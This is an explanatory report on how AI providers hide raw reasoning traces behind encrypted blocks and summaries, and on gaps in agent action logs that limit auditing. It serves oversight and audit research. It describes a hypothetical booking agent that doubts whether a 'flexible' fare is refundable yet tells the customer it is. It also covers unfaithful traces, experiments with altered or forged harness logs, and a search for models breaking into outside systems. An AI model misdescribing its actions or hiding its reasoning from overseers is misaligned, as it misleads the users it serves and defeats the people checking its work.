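# Why the reasoning and actions of some commercial AI products cannot be audited, and what that means for oversight

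## What reasoning traces and action logs are, and what an audit needs

Many commercial AI products write out their working before they answer, and some also act on a customer's behalf by searching the web, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. The written working is called a reasoning trace, and the record of actions is called an action log. Anyone who wants to know why a product gave bad advice or spent money it should not have has to start from these records, and the companies involved largely decide who can read them.

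### Tokens, traces and tool calls

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form of this training, in which the developer rewards a good final answer and does not grade the text before it, so training shapes that text only through its contribution to the answer. That text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. The raw trace is the trace exactly as the model wrote it. A reasoning summary is a shorter text about the raw trace that a company may show instead.

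A reasoning trace is part of the model's computation. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through a token the model has already written. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for reading traces on this, though they add that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

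Traces can be far longer than answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, a model produces 1,186 tokens of output, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 and can see the count, but can read only the 162 in the answer.

Most businesses use such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to another company's computers and receive the model's output. The provider is the company that runs the model and decides what the API returns, and the deployer is the business or public body that uses the model in its own product or work. Developers of open-weight models, however, publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run one of these models and read its raw trace.

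A model by itself can only produce text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to actions. The deployer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, and the model then either calls another tool or writes its answer. An agent is a product that repeats this loop over many steps to pursue a goal. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, and it usually also writes the action log, which records each tool call with its inputs, result and time.

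### One booking and the records it leaves

Suppose a travel company has built a booking agent on a provider's model, and a customer asks it to find and book a refundable flight from Boston to Lisbon for under $700. The agent could have the same tools as the airline agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents. Those tools, as listed in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), include ones for searching direct flights, booking a reservation and cancelling one. The *τ²-Bench* airline policy requires the agent to set out the details of a booking and get an explicit yes before making it, and the travel company applies the same rule.

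The model first writes a few lines of reasoning, in which it plans to look for direct flights and then check the fare conditions. It calls the search tool with the two airports and the date. The tool returns two fares, one at $590 with no refund and one at $640 labelled "flexible". The model writes in its reasoning that "flexible" might cover only changes and that the full fare rules would show whether it did, but it does not look them up. It tells the customer that the $640 fare is refundable, and the customer agrees to book it. The model calls the booking tool, receives a confirmation number and writes a closing message. Two weeks later the customer cancels and learns that the fare allows changes but no refund.

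That short exchange could leave five records on the two companies' systems.

| Record | Content in this case | Who writes it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The travel company's instructions, the tool list and the customer's request | Deployer and user | Deployer and provider; the user sees only the request |
| Raw trace | The model's working, with the remark about "flexible" | The model, on the provider's computers | Provider |
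| Tool calls | The search and the booking, with their inputs | The model | Deployer and provider |
| Tool results | Two fares with their labels, and the confirmation number | The airline's system, by way of the deployer's software | Deployer and provider |
| Messages to the user | The offer of a "refundable" fare and the closing message | The model | User, deployer and provider |

The airline will also have a record of the reservation, and the customer's bank will have a record of the payment. These records are useful for checking the others because neither the agent nor the travel company wrote them.

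The travel company can work out from the tool calls and results that the agent booked a fare labeled "flexible" and described it as refundable. It cannot tell whether the agent overlooked the difference or noted that the fare might not be refundable and went ahead anyway. The two faults need different remedies, and the only direct evidence of which one occurred is in the raw trace.

Five parties might want that evidence. The user wants the money back and an explanation. The deployer wants to know whether its own instructions were at fault, and whether other customers have bought the same fare. The provider wants to find weaknesses in its model. An outside auditor, independent of the provider, may be checking a general claim, such as that the agent never misdescribes a fare. A regulator wants to know whether the companies followed the law.

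Outside auditors can sometimes get raw reasoning traces that paying customers cannot. Customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cannot obtain the raw trace under any setting, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. They receive a summary written by a different model, or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that their software can store but not read. Yet Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave raw traces from their most capable internal models to METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, for a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise.

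Providers don't see everything either. When a tool runs on the deployer's side, as most do, the model receives a description of the tool and whatever result the deployer's software returns. If the travel company's software had cut the fare conditions out of the airline's reply to save space, the provider would hold an accurate copy of a truncated result. An auditor with full access to the provider but none to the travel company would blame the model for missing a condition it never received.

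### What it takes to be auditable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy evidence. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough of that evidence. Accountability is the goal, and it means an auditor can decide whether the system complied with a policy and who was responsible if it did not. Evidence can be exposed without being published. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, auditability means that "authorised parties" can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The same document advises developers to log reasoning traces alongside inputs, tool calls and outcomes.

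An audit also needs a specific claim to check, and "our agent is safe" is too vague. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls a claim auditable once it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The travel company might claim that in March every booking by its agent had the customer's prior approval of the price and the fare conditions. Under the paper's proposed rule, an auditor can find such a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and supporting it takes more evidence than contradicting it. A single booking without approval contradicts the claim, provided that the approval records for the period are complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no booking is missing from the records.

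In the teaching case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent emails documents outside a firm. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's name, but the separate server that issues permissions held no approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy required that approval, so the email broke the policy. Similarly, the customer in the flight example said yes, but to a refundable fare. A log with only the word "yes" and a time would make the booking look properly approved, so an auditor would need the exact terms that the customer saw.

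For the records themselves, the requirements come down to five tests:

- The record exists.
- The auditor can get it.
- It is complete.
- Nobody has altered it.
- It reports what really drove the behaviour.

The requirement that records exist is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's customers can enrol in zero data retention, and then their own software has to carry the encrypted reasoning from one request to the next. If that software discards the reasoning, there may be no copy left to examine. Records also disappear by accident. In another part of the email case, the firm lost an hour of its permission log while moving data between storage systems. Zhao and colleagues treat the email from that hour as undecidable, because missing records don't prove that anyone broke the policy, and they count the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

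A hidden trace fails the test of access. It may be intact on the provider's computers, but the travel company cannot use it to find out what happened to its customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of an audit on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It argues that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a safety evaluation or reveals whether a company softened bad results. It also accepts that companies have good reasons to keep many of these details confidential, and suggests arrangements such as letting a few members of the audit team read them on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Whether a trace passes the test therefore depends on who needs it, and the same trace can be accessible to METR but not to the travel company.

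A log can be incomplete because it omits whole events or because it omits the details that matter. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database. The log has an entry for the call but doesn't include the query or the data that came back, so an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened. In the flight example, the equivalent would be an entry reading "booking made, 14:02" with no fare code.

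Logs can also omit whole events. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records saved by several coding agents' harnesses with a second record kept outside the harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the records saved by SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lacked tool calls the model had made. When the model sent several calls at once, or a call with an invalid input, the harness refused the reply and stored neither the reply nor the refusal. The harness never ran the refused calls, so the logs omitted attempts rather than actions, but nothing in them showed that anything was missing. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the paper's checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

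Engineers usually protect a log against alteration with a digital signature or a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Neither method detects a log that was already wrong when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain verified in all 28. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

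Comparison with the second record did work. In one set of tests, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, it exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used only short coding tasks in a laboratory set-up, each lasting at most seven minutes, but accounting has long relied on the same principle. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, an auditor who relies on information from the company under audit must test whether that information is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. For the travel agent, the airline's reservation system can serve as the second record. Every booking in the log should appear in that system, and the log should include every booking made there through the agent.

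A raw trace is harder to check this way. If only the provider has kept a copy, an auditor who is given the trace has no independent copy to compare it with, and has to rely on the provider's controls or its word that the text is complete and unchanged.

A trace is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour, and even a complete, unaltered trace may not be. Korbak and colleagues describe traces as incomplete representations of a model's reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems, although nothing in the set-up gave the model a reason to hide anything. The booking agent's trace might have contained an argument that "flexible" means refundable when the choice actually depended on something the trace never mentions, such as the order in which the fares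 appeared. Giving the travel company the trace would solve the access problem but would not make the trace faithful.

Reading a trace is also different from studying a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Activations can carry reasoning that never appears in the written text, and an auditor needs access to the model's internals to examine them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, judges in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that methods for interpreting activations do not yet provide as much insight as the trace does.

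## How providers withhold a model's reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw reasoning trace from the businesses that pay for it, in much the same way. The model reasons in text. The provider's servers remove that text from the reply, replace it with a summary if the settings call for one, and keep the original available for the model's next step. Often the customer's software has to store an encrypted copy, which it cannot read, and send it back.

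### One request, step by step

Suppose the travel company in the earlier example built its booking agent on one of Anthropic's Claude models. When the customer asks for a refundable flight to Lisbon, the company's software sends a request containing its instructions, the tool list, the customer's message and a few settings, including `display`, which controls how much readable reasoning comes back.

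The model plans in its raw trace to look for direct flights, then writes a tool call for the search. Anthropic's server encrypts the full trace and puts the result in a field called the signature. Another field, for readable text, holds either a summary or nothing. The travel company receives these two fields, called a thinking block, along with the tool call.

The company's software runs the search and gets two fares. It then sends a new request with the whole conversation so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. The request includes the thinking block in its original place, followed by the tool call and the two fares. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and restores the original reasoning to the model's input, so the model can use the plan when generating its reply to the customer. The travel company receives and sends back the plan only in encrypted form, which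 it cannot read.

An agent that takes many steps accumulates many encrypted blocks. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a model asked to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model's first reply contains a call to the flight tool and an encrypted signature. The customer's software sends both back with the tool's result, which shows that the flight is delayed until noon. The model then replies with a call to the taxi tool for 10 a.m. and a second signature. The next request must include both signatures. Google Cloud compares a signature to a saved state that lets the model resume its reasoning after the tool has run. If the software omits a required signature, Gemini 3 models return an error.

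OpenAI and Google can store a conversation on their own servers, so the customer's next request needs only to include the previous one's identifier instead of resending the reasoning. When storage is turned off, OpenAI's API returns the encrypted reasoning by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* tells developers who manage their own conversations to resend every thought block exactly as they received it.

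The companies describe the contents of these blocks differently. Anthropic says its signature holds the full reasoning, and OpenAI says its equivalent holds the reasoning tokens. Google calls its signature an encrypted representation of the model's "internal reasoning state", which leaves open whether it contains the complete text.

Only the provider can decrypt a block, so if a travel company gave one to an outside auditor, the auditor could not read it.

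Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their rules for these blocks in 2026 to make distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the instructions, tools and messages before a thinking block have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to let it remove the block instead. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. OpenAI's API removes reasoning produced by GPT-6.2 and later models if the customer's software has inserted or edited anything earlier in the conversation.

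Anthropic also ties blocks from its newest models to the account that created them. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the API ignores a block sent from an unlinked account. One purpose is privacy, since a leaked conversation might otherwise expose whatever the reasoning contains. As a side effect, an auditor who continued the travel company's conversation from an unlinked account would be testing the model without its earlier reasoning.

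The check on earlier messages could, in principle, help an auditor detect some kinds of tampering without reading the reasoning. If the travel company had altered a message in its log and then resubmitted the log from its own account, any thinking block after the alteration would fail the check. The check would not cover text after the last block.

Even in normal use, a model may continue a conversation without its earlier reasoning. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read reasoning blocks that either of them produced. If the travel company's software moved a conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's API would drop the earlier reasoning and return no error. OpenAI removes reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family, and its response includes a field that gives the reason. Some older models, such as OpenAI's from before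 GPT-5.6, don't receive reasoning from previous turns by default and work only from the earlier messages.

Removing reasoning can mislead investigators because the log of a conversation may not show that anything was missing from the model's input. If the booking agent had noted its doubt about the word "flexible" and the software had then switched models, the new model would have answered the customer without that note. An auditor who knew about the note but not its removal might conclude that the agent had ignored it.

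### Summaries and empty fields

The `display` setting decides what the travel company sees when the model offers the $640 fare. The following mock reply uses Anthropic's format, with invented text and a shortened signature. With `display` set to `"summarized"`, the reply might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "Two fares are under $700. The $640 fare is
               flexible, which fits the refundable request.",
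  "signature": "h7Kx2Qw9..."
},
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "I found a refundable fare at $640. Shall I book it?"
}
```

With `display` set to `"omitted"`, the same reply would arrive with an empty field:

```
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "h7Kx2Qw9..."
},
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "I found a refundable fare at $640. Shall I book it?"
}
```

In the raw trace behind both replies, the model wrote that "flexible" might cover only changes. The invented summary omits that remark, so someone at the travel company who read it would reasonably conclude that the agent had never noticed the difference, when it had noticed and gone ahead. For this question, the summary could do more harm than the empty field because it points to the wrong fault.

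Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Whether a passing doubt counts as a key idea depends on the separate model that writes the summary. Customers cannot compare the summary with the original reasoning, and Anthropic's guide gives no error rate for the summaries.

The summary also plays no part in producing the answer, because the reasoning model never receives it. When the conversation continues, the server restores the original reasoning from the signature and ignores any text the customer has put in an empty field. The working-memory argument for reading raw traces therefore doesn't apply to summaries.

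Readers can easily mistake a summary for the model's raw reasoning because summaries often use the first person. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer asks GPT-6.2 Astra for the capital of France and requests a summary of its reasoning. The six-word answer comes with a four-sentence summary that reads like a transcript of someone thinking and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm. A reader cannot tell which phrases, if any, come from the raw reasoning.

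How much the summaries compress the reasoning varies between models. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic recommends using these lines to improve prompts. OpenAI offers summaries at more than one level of detail, and the levels available depend on the model.

The meaning of an empty field also depends on the provider. Claude models that decide when to reason may skip it on a simple request, and the reply then contains no thinking block. An empty Claude block therefore means that the model wrote something the customer cannot see. Google's API attaches a signature even when the model has barely reasoned, and it may omit the summary because there was too little to summarise. A signature without a summary is therefore weaker evidence that Google is withholding anything substantial.

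### Current settings

By late 2026 the three companies had arrived at the same default, in which customers get no readable reasoning unless they ask for it.

| Provider | Date of the guide | Models | Default | Most a customer can turn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Empty field and encrypted copy | Summary |
| OpenAI | 22 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | No readable reasoning | Summary |
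| Google | 23 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Final output and encrypted signature | Summary |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary of their reasoning unless the customer turns it off, but from Opus 4.7 onwards the summary is off by default. A beta setting shows only the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. Anthropic recommends leaving the reasoning field empty in products that don't show reasoning to their users, because the answer then starts to appear sooner, though the charge is the same.

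OpenAI's customers request reasoning summaries with a separate parameter, and they may have to verify their organisation before they can use summaries with the company's latest models. That could delay a deployer who looks for summaries only after something has gone wrong. Google's customers turn on summaries with a single setting, but some content, such as images the model produces while reasoning, may have no text summary.

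When summaries are off by default, there may be none to review later. A travel company that never changed the setting would have two weeks of empty summary fields by the time its customer complained about the refund. Turning summaries on then would help only with new conversations.

These settings control what the provider returns to the deployer, which then decides what to show its users. The travel company could request summaries for its engineers and show none of them to the customer, who would see the same chat window under every setting in the table.

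### Redacted blocks and refused requests

Anthropic sometimes withholds part of a trace for safety reasons, regardless of the display setting. The reply then contains a redacted block, which holds encrypted data and has no field for readable text. It has its own type, so a customer can distinguish it from an ordinary block with an empty field and can tell that Anthropic withheld something for safety reasons, but not what it was.

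When Anthropic first displayed Claude's reasoning, it said in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that it might encrypt parts of a trace that dealt with child safety, cyber attacks or dangerous weapons. The model could still use the encrypted material, because reasoning about a dangerous subject can end in a harmless answer. An encrypted block is therefore poor evidence that the model did anything wrong.

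Redacted blocks can also be missing from a customer's records. Anthropic warns developers that software that keeps only blocks of the type "thinking" will silently discard redacted ones. The warning is about conversations that break when software doesn't send the blocks back, but the same mistake in a logging program would leave an auditor with no sign that Anthropic had redacted anything.

Customers also cannot count on the model to repeat its hidden reasoning in its answer. Asking any of six models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, to include its internal reasoning in the reply may trigger a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic instead directs developers to the thinking blocks, which contain at most a summary. The travel company could still ask the agent why it called the fare refundable, but the agent would write that explanation after the booking,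 and it might not match what the model wrote at the time.

### What open-weight models leave readable

Whoever runs a model with published weights gets its raw trace as ordinary text on their machine. LightLLM is a program that runs such models. Its documentation, *Reasoning Parser*, describes how Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag and puts the answer after them. A parser uses the tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. It does not summarise or encrypt anything, and the operator can save the whole text. LightLLM handles the R1 and V3 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in much the same way.

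The choice now includes large, recent models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released the weights of its flagship model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has instructions for running the model on one's own server and gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory. A large company or a government institute could host the model itself, but a small travel agency would almost certainly pay someone else to do it.

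Some hosts return the full text of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, as it stood on 25 August 2026, describes a hosted service for the company's V4 models that returns the chain of thought in a readable field beside the answer. In DeepSeek's example, the customer can read the model's reason for each tool call alongside the call. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model writes that it needs tomorrow's date before it can call the weather tool. It calls a date tool, works out from the result that tomorrow is 20 April 2026, and requests the forecast.

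Like the American services, DeepSeek's service requires customers to send the model's reasoning back with the next request. If the request includes tools and the customer's software omits the reasoning, the API reports an error. DeepSeek's customers, however, send back readable text. Providers that encrypt the reasoning therefore do so by choice, since the tool loop only requires that it be sent back. Tencent Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's V4 models for its own customers, also returns the reasoning in a separate field.

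Even when a model's weights are available, its host can show customers less of the reasoning than they would see by running the model themselves. Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models*, in its version of 23 July 2026, states that the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code always returns its reasoning. It states that the larger Kimi K3 always reasons, but only that the reasoning "may be returned". By 29 November, Moonshot AI was telling developers who moved to K3.1 Pro to send back the complete reply, including the reasoning field, so the hosted service evidently still returned reasoning in at least some cases. The word "may" is weak evidence that Moonshot withholds anything, but it leaves customers of the hosted K3 without a guarantee that they will see the reasoning. Anyone who runs the K3.1 Pro weights can see that model's reasoning directly.

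A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also withhold the model's reasoning. If the travel company built its agent on Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could keep every raw trace and show its customers none of them. Publishing the weights lets whoever operates the model see its reasoning, but the operator may not be the person with the complaint.

Published weights also don't let an auditor recover a trace that nobody saved. The auditor could run the same model on the same flight request and read everything it wrote, but that would produce a new trace. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the new trace might include the question about "flexible" fares even if the original did not. Repeated runs can show how often the model makes a certain kind of mistake, but the auditor needs the original trace to learn what happened in a particular booking.

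### How hiding became the default

OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, from the start. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), said that users would see a summary written by a model instead of the raw trace. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and tried to make up for them partly by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers. The announcement also included sample traces from o1-preview, an early version. Software developers saw less than ChatGPT users did. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that the API charged for reasoning tokens but did not show them.

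DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of R1 in January 2025. Its guide to the hosted version invited customers to "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought, according to a copy of the DeepSeek documentation on another site. American providers later cited distillation as a reason for encrypting their models' reasoning.

For a few months Anthropic also showed raw reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, made its thought process "visible in raw form" to paying users and API customers, except for the encrypted passages on dangerous topics. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider the pros and cons for later models. In a footnote, it suggested a compromise in which a model's thoughts would be private by default but the model would be trained to answer truthfully when asked about them.

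Anthropic began summarizing its models' reasoning with Claude 4, released on 22 May 2025. It said the change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Initially, Anthropic said that a smaller model would condense only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and that the rest were short enough to display in full. Customers who needed raw traces could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode". The technical documentation from the same month, which Willison quoted, described the output more broadly as a summary of the full thinking process. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), dated 10 January 2026, likewise reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned full output and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. By November 2026 Anthropic's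 guide stated that the visible text is never the raw trace.

In May 2025, the same month that Anthropic made its change, Google began showing summaries instead of raw reasoning in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. It had already removed raw reasoning from its API. Developers objected in a thread on Google's forum titled *Massive Regression*, and VentureBeat quoted one who could no longer diagnose faults without the raw chain of thought. A Google employee conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions.

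Logan Kilpatrick, whom TechIssuesToday identified as a product lead for AI Studio and the Gemini API, also replied to the developers. He said the change could not have made the model's answers worse, because the model still reasoned with its full thoughts and Google summarized them afterward. He thought summaries suited the consumer Gemini app, where very few people read the reasoning, but he accepted that developers had a good case for raw text and said Google could explore restoring it in AI Studio. He expected this need to grow as models did more of their work, including tool use, inside the reasoning steps, and he could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems".

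Google's later guides tightened the handling of encrypted reasoning. With Gemini 3, Google began to enforce the return of thought signatures. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* presented the signatures as a way to preserve the reasons behind a model's decisions over many steps. They preserve those reasons for the model, while the September 2026 guide offers developers summaries and advises analysing them to understand a failure.

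## Which actions of an agent are recorded and shown

A travel company that cannot read its agent's reasoning still has the action log, but how much it can log depends on where each tool call runs. In the Lisbon booking, the log held almost everything the agent did because both calls went through the company's own software. Other agents act on the provider's servers, on other companies' websites, or through further agents that they start themselves, where the deployer doesn't have control.

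### Where a tool call runs

A tool call is easiest to log when it runs on the deployer's own machines, because the deployer's harness runs the tool and can store the full call and its output. Coding agents work this way when they edit files or run terminal commands on a developer's computer. But the harness does not automatically record a command's effects. If an agent runs a script that deletes 200 files and prints "done", the log may contain only the script's name and the word "done". To learn which files were deleted, the deployer would need a backup or the operating system's records.

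Some developers let outsiders check what their harness records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al.) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that the developers of seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had published the code of the harness or framework. An auditor can read that code to see which events it logs, even though the models behind Codex and Gemini CLI are closed.

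Providers also run some tools on their own servers. Anthropic labels calls to these tools `server_tool_use` to distinguish them from calls that the deployer's software has to run. The deployer can see that the model made the call, but its log can contain only what the provider sends back, because its own software never handled the call. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with its own browser and terminal. OpenAI can therefore log every page the agent opens and every command it runs, while the user sees only what the interface passes on.

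If the provider's server had run the travel company's fare search and cut the fare conditions out of the reply, the travel company would have had an incomplete record and no way of knowing that it was incomplete.

A third company can also run a tool, in which case the harness can store the request and the response but not what the tool did in between. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

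The same gap is wider on the open web, where browser agents click, type and move between pages on websites that belong to someone else. The harness can log a click on an airline's "Confirm booking" button, but only the airline can log what the click did. The airline's records would be a good check on the agent's log, but the airline often cannot tell which visits came from an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish a stable identifying label and a range of network addresses that a website can verify. Six use labels like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's.

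ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that cryptographically signs its requests. Websites can check each signature against a key that OpenAI has published. A website that kept the signed requests would have evidence of the agent's visits that did not depend on OpenAI's log.

An agent may also hand part of its job to a sub-agent. It sends instructions through a tool call, and the sub-agent runs its own loop of reasoning and tool calls before returning a result. The first agent's log contains the instructions and the result. The sub-agent's searches, failed attempts and discarded findings go into its own log, if the harness keeps one. When Anthropic searched its internal records in 2026 for signs that its models had broken into outside systems, it listed sub-agent logs among the records it had to include.

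Suppose the booking agent had sent a sub-agent to look for refundable fares, and the sub-agent had misread the word "flexible" and replied that it had found one for $640. The main log would show the booking agent accurately passing on that reply but not the sub-agent's misreading, so anyone who read only that log would find no error.

Several companies may each hold part of the record of a single task. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes a typical chain in which one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, with no single party clearly responsible for the whole. An auditor would have to get logs from each company and match the entries by time or a shared identifier.

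### Progress notes between tool calls

A complete action log can still be hard to follow, since a long task may involve hundreds of tool calls. Several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, can write short notes between calls to tell the person watching what they have just found and what they are about to do.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a login test fails after an hour. Before editing `auth.py`, the model writes that it has confirmed the cause, an expired token that the program never refreshes, and that it will add the missing step. The tool call that follows names the file and contains the new text, so a reader can check the stated plan against it. To check that the model had confirmed the cause, the reader would have to look at the earlier calls in which it read the code or ran the test.

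By default, a progress note reaches customers as a block with an empty text field, exactly like a block of hidden reasoning. With the beta setting for progress notes, the field contains a summary of the note, normally a sentence or two long. The model gets its full note back when the conversation continues, so it works from a different version than the person it wrote the note for.

Customers who turn on reasoning summaries also receive the notes, but nothing in the reply distinguishes a note from a summary. An auditor who reads that a fare is refundable therefore cannot tell whether the agent made that claim to a customer in a note or the words come from its reasoning, where they may be a guess that the model dropped a moment later.

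The notes also have gaps, because the model writes at most one before each tool call and may skip any of them. Anthropic warns that models write fewer notes in long chains of calls and at higher effort settings, so the runs that are hardest to follow may come with the least explanation. If a reply reaches its length limit soon after a tool call, the last note may be a stock sentence saying that this part of the response was interrupted, in place of unfinished work. A deployer that wants to know what the agent did therefore needs to save the calls and results rather than rely on the notes.

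Other products show the user the action before it happens. Staufer and colleagues found three developer tools that require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents, including ChatGPT Agent and the browser Opera Neon, have a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live.

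If the log keeps the terms the user saw, a confirmation can be better evidence than a progress note because it links the user's approval to a particular action.

### What 30 agents show their users

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 agents that could act with little supervision, were available to the public, and were either popular or made by an important developer. Twelve are chat products with tools, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms that businesses use to build agents. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and at least one other author checked each entry.

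The Index uses only public information, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. Its researchers opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The Index is therefore good evidence of what companies had told the public by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of what their products record.

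On the records that users can see, the Index gives three counts:

- Ten agents provide detailed traces of their actions along with visible chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Six show summarised reasoning without detailed traces of their tool calls.
- Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only notify users who have reached their usage limit.

These counts of the 30 agents may overlap, because the Index has separate fields for traces of individual runs and for usage monitoring. A notice that a user has reached a limit doesn't help anyone find out what the agent did, but an agent among the twelve could still show a detailed trace of each task.

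For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Some of these platforms may have good logs that only paying customers can see. The question matters most for agents that start by themselves. Six of the platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, can run an agent in response to an event such as a new email. No person is involved while the agent works, so a customer needs a stored log, not just a live display, to find out what happened.

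The phrase "visible chain-of-thought reasoning" could mean a raw trace or a summary. Most of the 30 agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose providers were withholding raw traces by the cut-off date. An agent built on one of their current reasoning models could ordinarily show a summary at most, whatever the interface called it. The exceptions would be agents on older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents from developers that run their own models, as the Chinese companies in the Index do.

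At most ten agents therefore showed raw reasoning, and probably far fewer did. The more dependable difference is that the ten show their tool calls in detail and the six do not. A detailed trace would show the Lisbon customer whether the agent had ever opened the fare rules, which a summary of its reasoning might leave out.

### Perplexity's Comet

The AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. Perplexity advertises it for jobs such as sorting an inbox, ordering groceries and planning a holiday. While the agent works, the browser window is tinted and a sidebar lists what it is doing. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry describes this display as a visible chain of thought and an action trace "documenting all activity".

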